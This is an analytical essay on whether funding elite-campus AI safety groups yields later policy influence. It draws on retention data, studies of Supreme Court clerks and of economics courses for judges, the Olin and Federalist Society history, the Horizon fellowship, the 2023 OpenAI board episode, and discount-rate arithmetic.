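Joey counted someone who switched their donations from AI safety research to malaria nets as having stayed in effective altruism. That makes sense for measuring whether people remain altruistic. But a minister who once worried about AI and now cares only about malaria is a loss to a funder who recruited her for her future influence over AI. Retention figures for effective altruism as a whole therefore overstate how many people will still prioritize AI.

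Party loyalty, the most durable attitude, is a poor guide to whether students' views on AI will last. Elections, news and family arguments remind people of their party throughout their lives, but people get no such regular reminders of the risks of a particular technology. The facts about AI will also change, so a student who learned about it in 2026 and held exactly the same opinions in 2046 would be a bad policymaker. Students need to stay concerned about the risks and interested enough to keep learning.

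Most of the unpaid volunteers in the 1964 Freedom Summer civil rights project were college students, and several people were murdered during the project. About 20 years later, according to figures that West collected, 48 percent of the volunteers were active in some social movement, but only 11 percent were very involved in the antinuclear movement, a major cause at the time. They had originally volunteered for civil rights, so the second figure doesn't show how many stuck to their original cause. It does suggest that people can remain activists for decades without contributing much to a given campaign.

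People who leave the community can stay interested in its concerns, so treating them all as lost is the opposite error. A permanent secretary who hasn't been to an effective altruism event in fifteen years, but still reads every paper on AI risk she is sent, is exactly the kind of person that recruiting for influence is meant to produce. Anyone who measured retention by conference attendance or survey responses would count her as a dropout.

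Commenters on Joey's post also distinguished people whose values have changed from people who keep their values but find them harder to act on. One said that after she had a baby, others in the movement assumed she no longer cared about having an impact. Even well-informed observers can misjudge who has left. In the same thread, someone listed 17 early members of CEA's team and estimated that about three-quarters were still highly dedicated after six and a half years. One person whose status was listed as unknown was working at CEA again by 2022, and another listed as active had stopped identifying with the movement by 2020.

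### Who would have cared anyway

The premise also assumes that recruits wouldn't have reached the same convictions on their own, which gets less attention. Freedom Summer offers a rough test, because some applicants withdrew before the project began. Twenty years later, 33 percent of those who withdrew were active in a social movement, compared with 48 percent of the volunteers. If the two groups are comparable, around two-thirds of the volunteers' later activism would have happened without that summer. Those who withdrew may well have been less committed from the start, in which case the project made even less difference.

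Whitfield reached a similar figure using a different method. Surveys of pledgers suggest that about a third of the money they give would not have gone to charity without Giving What We Can. People's guesses about what they would otherwise have done may be unreliable, but a third is a reasonable starting value for K, the counterfactual effect. Multiplying it by Todd's estimate that 41 percent remain after 20 years gives about 14 percent of the recruit's original value. Using Joey's rate instead gives 2 percent.

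K may be falling for AI in particular. A computer science student who hears about AI risk from lecturers, employers and the news needs a student group less than a student in 2015 did.

### Pressure on the way up

Joey found no single reason why people drifted, but many cases involved life changes such as moving from university to work, changing city or employer, marrying, or having children. He concluded that people should be wary of spending many years building general career capital before doing any good with it. He thought it better to gain experience that is useful straight away, or qualifications that make it harder to slip into an ordinary career. The influence rationale requires nearly the opposite, since recruits have to spend decades acquiring the kind of prestige that other employers will pay for.

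Todd expected social ties to be a better predictor of who stays than professed dedication. An employee of a safety organisation has those ties at work, while junior lawyers and party researchers work with people who care about other things and whose good opinion they need to get promoted. One commenter on Joey's post argued that people tend to change what they do first and then adjust their values to match. If so, a recruit who keeps quiet about AI for ten years to get ahead may no longer care much about it by the end.

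This makes the Bennington results less reassuring, because the students most respected by their peers also took on most of the college's outlook. Perhaps people with a talent for leadership quickly absorb the views of those around them, or groups respect people who agree with them. Either way, a recruit who rises to the top of a political party has probably absorbed much of the party's outlook, and a senior manager who owns shares in a frontier lab has a strong incentive to believe that its next model is safe enough to release. The rate at which donors or charity staff keep their views would probably be too optimistic an estimate for either recruit.

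Some careers, though, would keep recruits working on the subject. An official at Britain's AI Security Institute deals with dangerous capabilities every week and is more likely to become an expert in the subject than to forget it. An organisation that believes in the influence rationale could steer its recruits towards such posts. It would need to keep in touch for decades with those who choose Parliament or a law firm instead, as TFA does with its alumni, and this costs money every year after the introductory course ends.

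## How much one person in a position can change

The fourth premise is that recruits who reach high office and still hold their convictions will have enough discretion to act on them. A job title is a poor guide to how much discretion its holder has.

### Judges, politicians and officials

Judges have wide discretion over a narrow set of questions. In May 2026 a federal court in Oakland, California, heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk wanted the court to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury had only an advisory role. The decision therefore belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who accepted the jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. A different ruling might have changed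 who runs a leading AI lab. But judges can't start cases themselves. Gonzalez Rogers could rule only on the claims Musk had brought, and a higher court can overturn her.

Legislators can raise a subject whenever they like, but they can decide almost nothing alone. In August 2026, Senator Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about companies losing control of their technology (Sanders, 2026). Any senator can send such a letter, and the companies can ignore it. Euronews (2026) reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. It would outlaw the development of superintelligent AI, pause other advanced work until a new regulator set safety rules, and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. To become law, the bill would normally need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators,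 a majority of the House and the president's signature. Sanders has one vote and sits with the minority, the kind of situation Christiano's discount for unusual aims was meant to cover.

Governors and ministers can do more by themselves. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill that both chambers of the legislature had passed. A year later he signed SB 53, which was less strict. A British minister whose party has a majority can usually get a bill through Parliament if the prime minister agrees and keeps the minister in the post.

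Even so, people in these posts often use their power to do what voters already want. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, governors from opposite parties, moved to pause or restrict data centres in the summer of 2026. They had earlier welcomed the industry but changed course after polls turned against it.

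Civil servants and congressional aides word drafts and choose which facts and options reach the person who decides, though they can't vote on a bill or sign one, and their superiors can overrule them. Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, for example, have proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology monitor how developers use AI to do AI research. If the bill passed, officials at the institute would have to decide what counts as AI research done by AI, how to measure it, and which companies to ask, and those choices might matter more than most of the votes cast for the bill.

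### Whether Supreme Court clerks move justices

Supreme Court clerks provide some of the best evidence on whether junior elite graduates change their superiors' decisions. William Rehnquist, who had clerked at the Court and later became chief justice, dismissed the idea that an eminent judge would abandon settled views because a "stripling clerk" said so. But the political scientists Artemus Ward and David Weiden think clerks probably have more power than they should, according to The New York Sun's *Clerks Acquire More Influence Over Supreme Court*.

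It is hard to settle this by comparing clerks' politics with justices' votes, because conservative justices tend to hire conservative clerks. Bonica, Chilton and colleagues (2019), in *Legal Rasputins?*, got round the problem by using the timing of the hiring. Justices choose their clerks well before the job starts, on average ten months before in a small survey of former clerks. The choice can therefore reflect what a justice thought at the time, but not a change of mind that comes later. Bonica and colleagues compared each justice's votes in consecutive terms:

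change in conservative share of votes = β × change in clerks' average ideology + trends + everything else

They measured clerks' ideology by the political donations the clerks made over their lives, which they found for 72 percent of 1,599 clerks. They used 66,209 votes that justices cast between 1960 and 2009. They estimated β at about 1 percentage point for each standard deviation of ideology. A justice's most liberal and most conservative sets of clerks typically differed by nearly two standard deviations, so replacing the liberal set with the conservative one would raise the conservative share of votes by about 2 points from a base of 47 percent, a 4 percent increase in conservative votes.

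The effect was much larger in important cases. It was 17 percent in cases that reached the front page of the *New York Times*, 22 percent in those that experts rated as legally significant, and 12 percent in those where the justices were more evenly divided. In minor cases it was close to zero. Bonica and colleagues infer that clerks persuade justices, because if justices were leaving decisions to their clerks, the effect should be greatest in minor cases.

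In the 2000s the Court decided an average of 92 cases a term, so two points is fewer than two votes a year by one justice, and a change that size requires replacing all of the justice's clerks. If four clerks share the effect equally, replacing one with someone from the opposite end of the justice's usual range of clerks changes less than half a vote a year. The true effect could be about twice as large, because missing donation records make the measure of ideology less accurate and probably shrink the estimate. The effect also seems to end when the clerks leave. Bonica and colleagues found no clear link between clerks' ideology and their justice's votes in the two terms before the clerks arrived or the two after they left.

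A clerk convinced of the dangers of AI would probably have less effect than this, because the study measured ordinary liberal and conservative leanings, which bear on many cases, and very few cases concern AI. The estimated effect also varied by subject. It was largest for disputes over free speech and other First Amendment rights, at 3 points per standard deviation, and Bonica and colleagues could not distinguish it from zero for economic disputes. A clerk might therefore have more influence over whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech than over how to regulate the company that sells it.

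Congressional aides may have more influence over their bosses than Supreme Court clerks do. Bonica and colleagues point out that politicians often hire staff for expertise they lack themselves, while a justice always knows more law than a recent graduate. Few members of Congress know much about machine learning, so an aide who does could settle many technical details. The Horizon fellowship places such people in government partly for this reason. The clerk study doesn't test whether aides have this influence. Members of Congress also have to think about voters and party leaders, unlike justices, who are appointed for life.

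Former clerks can have a different sort of influence. *The Influence of Personalized Knowledge at the Supreme Court*, an analysis of forty years of votes, found that lawyers arguing before a justice they once clerked for were 16 percent more likely to win that justice's vote than otherwise identical lawyers who had never clerked. The advantage was almost as large over lawyers who had clerked for a different justice, so it seems to come from knowing the particular justice.

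Empirical SCOTUS's *The Ultimate Guide to Supreme Court Clerk Pipelines* (2025) lists some striking careers among the clerks of the 2002 term. Adam Mortara argued the case that ended affirmative action in college admissions, and Jonathan Mitchell devised a Texas law that banned most abortions. These examples show what a former clerk can achieve with twenty years and the support of a legal movement, but not how often this happens, because they were picked for their fame. Clients can also hire this skill through law firms, which pay new recruits from the Court signing bonuses of nearly half a million dollars. An AI company can afford those firms more easily than a safety charity can.

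### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

In November 2023, people with safety concerns held and used formal power over OpenAI, a frontier lab. The board of a non-profit controlled OpenAI's business and could dismiss its chief executive. Investors, including Microsoft, the largest, had no vote.

Some of the directors had come to the board through effective altruism. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on the board. He left in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined that September. OpenAI (2021) introduced her as an AI policy expert from a research centre at Georgetown University, and its co-founder Greg Brockman praised her thinking on long-term risks. Another director, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, had also served on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA.

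Toner did not come through an Ivy-Plus group. According to the biographical article *Helen Toner*, she first encountered effective altruism as a student at the University of Melbourne, where she graduated in chemical engineering in 2014. She then worked for GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky had co-founded, and for Open Philanthropy, studied Chinese in Beijing, and took a master's at Georgetown. Her case supports recruiting students for later influence, since she joined OpenAI's board only about seven years after graduating, but it doesn't support recruiting them at a handful of American and British universities.

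On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive and board member, and Brockman as chairman. The four were Toner; McCauley; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. They said in a public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Evidence from the Musk trial has since given more detail on why the board fired Altman. CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Toner testified to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy.

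According to the summary that OpenAI published, the law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the affair for a committee of the new board, found that the decision arose from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But directors who can't trust what a chief executive tells them can't supervise safety either. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes testimony by Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review.

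WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but the dismissal lasted only days. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them were expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors couldn't make anyone stay, and without its staff and Microsoft's computers OpenAI would have been worth very little. Sutskever signed the letter too, and later testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction. On 21 November the company agreed to take Altman back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

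The directors' poor handling probably made their defeat quicker and more complete, but any board in this position would have had far less discretion than its legal powers implied. WilmerHale found that the directors hurried, gave no warning to important stakeholders, made no full inquiry and didn't foresee the upheaval. They might have kept more of the staff by publishing their evidence at once. But a warning to Microsoft would also have given Altman time to organise, and even with better preparation, employees could still have left to work elsewhere.

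The directors' education also fits poorly with the influence rationale for recruiting at elite universities. At least three of the four who voted to remove Altman had not been undergraduates at an Ivy-Plus university. Sutskever studied at the University of Toronto and D'Angelo at Caltech. Altman attended Stanford, and Brockman attended Harvard and MIT.

### What a lab employee can do

Most people who join a frontier lab will never sit on its board. They can try to make its models safer through their own work, object internally, or leave and say why.

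Safety work needs the least discretion, since a finding can be useful whatever the researcher's rank. Influence over a release depends on managers' willingness to listen, and Murati's testimony suggests that a chief executive can easily bypass an internal review.

A lab can easily ignore one objector but not employees who act together, as OpenAI's board learned when staff threatened to walk out in 2023. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. A threat to walk out over an unsafe release would put far more pressure on a lab than this request to the government.

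On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, aged 27, resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI, and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before he would have received any of the shares the company had promised him. More senior colleagues usually have more to lose by speaking out.

The posts drew over 100 million views within days. Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, made a very similar complaint when he left in 2024 and got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, got about 1 million. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell".

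The resignation's effect is much less clear. Sanders and Casar had unveiled their bill five days earlier. The day before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned that the world was unprepared and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* describes a 12 September blog post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Coxon may have hastened that post, but there was already growing pressure from several sources.

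Lichtenberg attributes the size of the reaction mainly to timing, since opposition to data centres had made the public more willing to listen. He adds that a post can also spread for nearly arbitrary reasons, so its reach is no evidence that its claims are truer than Sharma's. A resignation may therefore draw wide attention, but a recruiter can't count on it. Nobody could have predicted that a 27-year-old would get far more attention than the former head of a safety team. A researcher can also resign from a lab only once, and the lab then has one fewer employee who shares the concern.

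### Caution or capability

Coxon's career fits both common views of what happens when someone worried about AI joins a lab. In the favourable view, the lab gains someone who argues for caution, and that person gains knowledge and credibility that an outsider wouldn't have. People paid attention to Coxon because he had worked at two of the companies he was criticising.

On the unfavourable reading, the employee speeds up the race. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its general knowledge and ability, so for three years he helped build what he later warned about. Anthropic's history raises the same worry on a larger scale. Its founders left OpenAI and set up a company that presented itself as more safety-minded, and Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes the two companies as in steep competition.

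Defenders of lab jobs reply that the company would have filled the post anyway, perhaps with someone who didn't care about safety. This is a good argument when many applicants are nearly as able. It is weakest for exceptional engineers, whom labs can't easily replace and whom recruiters most want to find. The same argument, when used to defend pretraining work, also weakens the case for taking a safety job, since somebody else might have done that work too.

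A recruit's job is probably the best guide to whether placing them at a lab does more good than harm. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities does little to speed up the race between labs and may give managers a reason to delay. A pretraining researcher helps make models more capable from the first week, with a small chance of influencing decisions later. An organisation that sends students to labs and counts every placement as a success is assuming that the good outweighs the harm in every case.

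### Who reaches the posts with most discretion

The chief executives of frontier labs appear to have more discretion over AI than anyone outside the top of government. Altman returned to his job after a board with the legal power to fire him did so. But competition limits what these executives can do. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, but still published a plan to keep building. Several of these executives attended elite universities, but there are too few such posts for a campus group to realistically plan on filling one.

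Presidents, prime ministers, senior ministers and governors come next, because they can sign, veto or direct. How well recruiting at elite universities reaches them depends on the country. Recruiting at Oxford and Cambridge reaches many of the future ministers and officials who will run British departments. Recruiting at Ivy-Plus colleges is a worse way to reach future American governors, since most current ones, including Newsom, Abbott and Shapiro, studied elsewhere. Elite law schools are a route to becoming a judge, and judges have plenty of discretion but little control over when an AI case reaches them.

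People from campus AI safety groups more often go into research posts and technical jobs at labs, where one person has very little say in what the company does. OpenAI's staff defeated their board because so many of them acted together. A funder who drew a lesson from this would want as many concerned engineers as possible in each lab, recruited from wherever labs hire, and would care less about whether any of them seemed likely to become a director.

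Sanders and Cruz, the senators who took up superintelligence, also did so without needing a student group. They graduated from Chicago and Princeton, respectively, decades before campus AI safety groups existed, and were already in office when they began to speak about the issue.

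## Recruiting students compared with persuading people already in office

The fifth premise is that recruiting students achieves more, for the same money and effort, than persuading people already in positions of influence. Persuading a sitting judge or senator removes much of the uncertainty, because P, the chance of reaching the post, is already 1, and the new conviction only has to last until the person leaves office. But officials are hard to reach, have little time and may have made up their minds long ago.

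Few funders have tried both approaches on a scale that allows a comparison. The John M. Olin Foundation did, in American law.

### Olin's money for law students

John M. Olin was an industrialist who wanted his fortune spent on defending free markets. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System* reports that between 1977 and 2002 his foundation spent more than $68 million on law and economics, a school of thought that judges legal rules by their costs, benefits and incentives. The money paid for professorships, fellowships, conferences and research centres at Chicago, Miami and UCLA, and then at Harvard, Yale, Stanford and other prestigious law schools. Less prominent schools followed, as the foundation had expected.

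Another reason to work at elite universities is that other universities copy their courses, which can spread ideas even if no student gains power. Law schools, for example, hire their professors from a few schools and want to teach what those schools teach. This is probably a much weaker reason to start a student club, since universities copy each other's clubs less than their courses.

Olin also paid for scholarships for "Olin Fellows" at Yale Law School. In a 2000 memo, the foundation noted with satisfaction that 61 of them had become law professors. The political scientist Steven Teles, who wrote a history of the conservative legal movement, suspected that some of this success came from attaching Olin's name to people who "would have ended up succeeding regardless".

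David Bernstein, a law professor and former Olin Fellow at Yale, called that an understatement on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In his time Yale gave financial aid only according to need, so Olin's money replaced grants that the school would have made to the same students. The fellows were no better off, and Yale had more to spend on things Olin would probably have disliked. The only other benefit Bernstein remembered was a yearly invitation to a reception at a professor's house. He thought the title helped on a CV but doubted that it changed many careers. If he is right, a programme could count 61 professors among its alumni and still have had almost no effect on what they went on to do.

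Olin's later fellowships did more for the people who received them. From 1997, the foundation and the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, paid young lawyers to spend a year at a law school writing the articles they needed to get a teaching job. In *The John M. Olin Fellowships and the Advancement of Conservatism*, Cady (2016) found that 32 of 48 fellows had tenured or tenure-track posts at American law schools. In earlier years, only about 12 percent of all applicants for such jobs had succeeded.

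But the fellows were unusually strong applicants. Four-fifths had clerked for a federal appeals court and about a quarter for the Supreme Court. Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the Supreme Court in 2020, had clerked there before her fellowship in 2001. One fellow told Cady that he would not have become an academic without the year off, so the fellowship did change some careers. Even so, most fellows didn't use their teaching to promote conservative ideas, and some without tenure hid their views for fear of losing their jobs.

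### A two-week course for federal judges

Henry Manne, a law professor, founded the Economics Institute for Federal Judges in 1976. Any federal judge could apply, and Manne's centre paid for a beachside hotel and let judges bring their families. The course lasted at least two weeks, and its teachers included the economists Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. Manne recalled writing to eleven large corporations for money and getting $10,000 from each. Mayeux's *Three Ways of Explaining the Rise of "Law and Economics"* names the Olin Foundation among the conservative funders of Manne's work, although he and the foundation later fell out.

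By 1990 about 40 percent of federal judges, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas, had taken the course. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) tested whether the course changed their decisions.

Judges who already liked economics may have been keener to go, so comparing them with judges who stayed away would prove little. Ash and colleagues instead compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, and set the change against that of colleagues on the same court who attended in other years:

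decision = judge's usual tendency + court's tendency that year + γ × (1 if after the course, otherwise 0) + everything else

The effect of the course is γ. Courts assign most cases at random, so judges on the same court in the same year should get similar cases. Manne's centre gave places to whoever applied first, and from 1977 until the late 1980s it had more applicants than places, so the year a judge attended depended partly on their place in the queue.

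In the years just after the course, appeals judges used more economic language in their opinions, by about a third of a standard deviation, and voted against labour and environmental agencies about 16 percentage points more often. Trial judges became 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was 8 points for non-drug crimes, but for drug offences it was smaller and could have been due to chance. Friedman liked to open his lectures with the case for legalising drugs, which may partly explain the difference.

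Some judges changed how they reasoned without adopting their teachers' politics. Robert Carter, a trial judge who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists had Neanderthal views on race. He still credited the course with teaching him to weigh the cost of a social good against its benefits.

The study covers only judges who chose to attend, and those who never did may have been harder to persuade. It also can't show how long the effects lasted, because the comparison judges took the course too, some only a few years later. When Ash and colleagues included all years, the change in language nearly disappeared, but the change in votes against agencies didn't.

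The result for agencies is uncertain because judges were already voting against the agencies more often in the three years before attending. Some may have signed up because their views were changing. The trend disappears under some adjustments, but Ash and colleagues accept that they can't rule out this explanation.

They also suggest that the course could account for a tenth of the rise in conservative voting on the appeals courts between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They multiply a 5-point effect on economic cases by the 40 percent of judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a total rise of 20. But the 5-point estimate has a standard error of 7 points, so the data are also consistent with no effect.

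Even if these problems greatly inflated the estimate, the course compares well with placing young people in junior posts. Replacing a Supreme Court justice's most liberal set of clerks with the most conservative one shifts that justice's votes by about 2 points. If only a quarter of the estimated effect on agency cases were real, two weeks of lectures would have shifted votes by 4 points, though in a narrower set of cases.

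Federal judges may be unusually easy to teach, since they decide cases on many subjects and expect to learn from experts. A senator is unlikely to spend two weeks at a seminar on AI. But elected officials do sometimes respond to evidence. Ash and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in Brazil in which mayors who heard the results of policy research changed their beliefs and their policies.

### The Federalist Society

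The strongest example for starting with students comes from the same movement. Steven Calabresi, Lee Liberman Otis and David McIntosh founded the Federalist Society in 1982 as a club for conservative students at Yale and Chicago law schools. About 70 students travelled to Yale for its first conference, and Olin helped pay their fares. Over two decades the foundation gave the Society more than $5.5 million, about a twelfth of what it spent on law and economics. Eugene Meyer, the Society's president, said the Society "might not exist at all" without this support.

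Few investments in students are likely to have produced more. McIntosh entered the House of Representatives in January 1995, and Spencer Abraham, who had helped the founders raise money while at Harvard Law School, entered the Senate on the same day. The Society grew into the main professional network for conservative lawyers, and its leaders went on to advise Republican presidents on judicial appointments. An organiser who wants AI safety to have similar influence in 2060 has good reason to study the Society.

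But unlike a group that introduces students to a new cause, the Society began with members who were already conservatives and lacked company, speakers and contacts. Most would presumably have stayed conservative without it, so it mainly made a difference by helping them find each other and helping presidents find them. It also had a political party that wanted to appoint people like its members, which AI safety does not have.

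The Society never relied on students alone. Robert Bork gave the main speech at its first conference, and the other speakers included Antonin Scalia and two sitting judges, Richard Posner and Ralph Winter. Manne's course similarly helped to remove the stigma from law and economics, according to Mayeux's summary of Teles, because ideas that judges took seriously couldn't be crazy. Students are easier to recruit to a cause that powerful people already respect. The senators and chief executives who now talk about the dangers of AI may therefore be helping campus groups more than those groups will ever help them.

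Olin's success may have other explanations. Mayeux also discusses a historian who credits the economic turmoil of the 1970s and a law professor who credits a generation of young legal scholars tired of their teachers' ideas. If either is right, American law was already moving in the direction Olin and Manne were pushing it. A funder who copied their methods in a less favourable decade might get much less for the money.

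### Placing people who already have expertise

Funders can also help people who already know a technical subject move into government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service does this for AI and biotechnology. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had been hiring for a Washington think tank and kept meeting technical experts who had no policy experience and nowhere to get it. Open Philanthropy hosted the project at first and provided almost $3 million for its 2022 fellows.

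Horizon trains its fellows part-time for about ten weeks and then introduces them to congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. When an office and a fellow choose each other, Horizon pays the salary for a year or two and the office directs the work. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement from early 2026, says that more than 80 fellows had taken up posts since 2022 and 35 more would that year.

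Some of these posts were close to important decisions from the start. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), a hostile account, reported that Senators Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The three senators were the Senate majority leader's chief allies on AI legislation, and Horizon was then about a year old.

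New graduates can't go straight into such offices through Horizon. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes three levels for the 2027 fellowship. Junior fellows, who usually have less than three years' experience, can go only to think tanks. Full fellows need about three years' experience or a doctorate. A new senior level, for people with at least twelve years' experience, pays at least $190,000 and leads to posts advising senior decision-makers. Horizon also runs a faster scheme for executive branch offices. Ogar (2026), in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*, says this scheme is intended for people who can contribute "from day one".

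A funder who supports Horizon can't be sure what the fellows will argue for. Zwetsloot says the institute takes no policy positions and doesn't select people for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Its critics doubt its independence, but if Zwetsloot is right, the fellowship supplies expertise without determining the fellows' views. Someone who wants officials to hold a particular view would need to persuade the fellows as well as place them.

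Horizon reports that over 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Like Olin's count of 61 professors, this figure alone doesn't show how much the program helped, because people who apply for a policy fellowship already want to work in policy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* recommends Horizon to donors but says it is too early to judge the effect on fellows' careers with confidence.

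Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025), in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, measured that effect for four other American public-service fellowships. They followed 2,141 people and compared fellows with finalists who did not take up a place. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to have a government job. The gap then narrowed but was still present eight years after the programme began. Of the finalists who did not take up a place, 57 percent also worked in government at some point. Selectors may have picked the stronger finalists, so the true effect could be smaller than 30 points.

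If Horizon had the same effect, it would produce 30 extra government employees for every 100 fellows. A full fellow costs about $150,000 a year in salary and stipends, so each extra employee would cost $500,000, before overheads and without counting anything the fellows achieve during their placements.

Suppose, for illustration, that an introductory course costs $500 per student. The same $500,000 would then pay for 1,000 Ivy-Plus students. At average odds, the group would have about a 1 in 11 chance of including a future senator. At Todd's retention rate for highly engaged members, it would have about a 1 in 50 chance of including one who still cared about AI. That senator would take office in about 2060. The group would also produce some researchers, aides and donors, who would have to account for nearly all of the course's value. The extra official would be at work within about two years,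 but probably in a post with much less power than a senator's.

### Donors and senators who came to the subject later

The founders of Good Ventures, the largest private source of money for AI safety, were not recruited on campus. Dustin Moskovitz left Harvard in 2004 to build Facebook. Harvard had no effective altruism group he could have joined, because Giving What We Can, one of the first effective altruist organisations, began in Oxford in 2009. He was already a billionaire when he and Cari Tuna started the foundation in 2011, and the couple were persuaded to fund AI safety after they had the money.

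Effective altruists reached Sam Bankman-Fried while he was a student and Dustin Moskovitz when he was already a billionaire, but two cases are too few to compare the approaches. Nobody has counted the billionaires who heard the same arguments as Moskovitz and gave nothing, or the students who finished an introductory course and forgot about it.

Politicians already in office can also take up the subject quickly. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, testified to a Senate subcommittee about the threat AI might pose to human survival. Politico quotes Senator Mitt Romney saying afterwards that the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". In December 2024 Romney introduced a bill on extreme risks from AI. It didn't pass, and he left the Senate the following month.

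Romney's case supports both approaches. One hearing did more to alarm him than most student groups could do in decades. But people who persuade officials have to start again whenever one retires or loses an election, while a cohort of students could, in principle, supply sympathetic officials for forty years.

### What a 20 percent discount rate does to later influence

Whether those forty years are worth much depends on how soon the important decisions about AI will be made. When CEA estimated the value of a Campus Specialist, it reduced future benefits by 20 percent a year:

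value today = value when the benefit arrives ÷ 1.2^(years until then)

Influence that arrives after 20 years is divided by about 38, so it is worth 2.6 percent of the same influence now. The table compares this result with those at lower rates. The last row shows the results for the time it would take a 20-year-old to reach the Senate at the usual age.

| Years until the influence arrives | Value today at 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
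|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 83% | 69% |
| 5 | 78% | 62% | 40% |
| 10 | 61% | 39% | 16% |
| 20 | 38% | 15% | 2.6% |
| 34 | 19% | 4% | 0.2% |

CEA assumed that a recruit adds the same value in every year of a 40-year career. At a 20 percent discount rate, the first four years account for more than half of the total, and the last 20 for less than 3 percent. About three-quarters of CEA's $80 million comes from recruits' first eight years of work, before any of them is likely to run a department, so the figure is mostly an estimate of their value under the talent rationale.

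Supporters of the influence rationale can answer that a career isn't equally valuable every year. At a 20 percent annual discount rate, a recruit who gains power after 20 years has to be 38 times as useful per year as someone who is useful now to be worth the same, and after 34 years nearly 500 times. Multiples that large aren't absurd for a senator. By 80,000 Hours' rough estimate, a member of Congress can redirect $750 million a year, which is 375 times CEA's $2 million, though redirecting money is worth much less than creating the same amount of value. With a high discount rate, the argument depends on the few recruits who reach the very top.

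CEA gave no reason for choosing 20 percent. The rate might cover people dropping out, other people doing the same work later, or the chance that the crucial decisions will already have been made. Anyone who uses it should check what it includes before also multiplying by S and T, because counting the same risk twice will make student recruitment look worse than it is.

### If AI arrives within a few years

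Some AI companies expect to reach their goals in much less time than a political career takes. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An American student who joined a campus group as a third-year in autumn 2026 will graduate about two months after that date, and one who joined as a first-year will graduate in 2030.

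An automated researcher could speed up AI development, so several years of progress might happen in one. If governments and companies settle the main rules during that period, the decisions will mostly be made by people who hold office now or are about to. Recruiting students for influence in the 2040s would then be nearly worthless, and a funder would do better to spend the money on briefing current officials and placing experienced staff.

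OpenAI could miss its target date, and politics would continue even after an automated researcher was built. The United States dropped the first atomic bombs in 1945, but the treaty that still limits the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature in 1968, when people who had been students at the end of the war were in their forties. Governments may be revising AI rules for just as long, in which case some of today's students will help write them.

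A funder who is unsure about timing can weight scenarios by their probability. A funder who sees a one in four chance that major decisions about AI will still be open in 20 years should value influence at that date at about a quarter of what it is worth today, before allowing for dropout. This is equivalent to a discount rate of about 7 percent a year. CEA's 20 percent rate would imply a chance of about 1 in 38, which seems too confident given how much informed people disagree.

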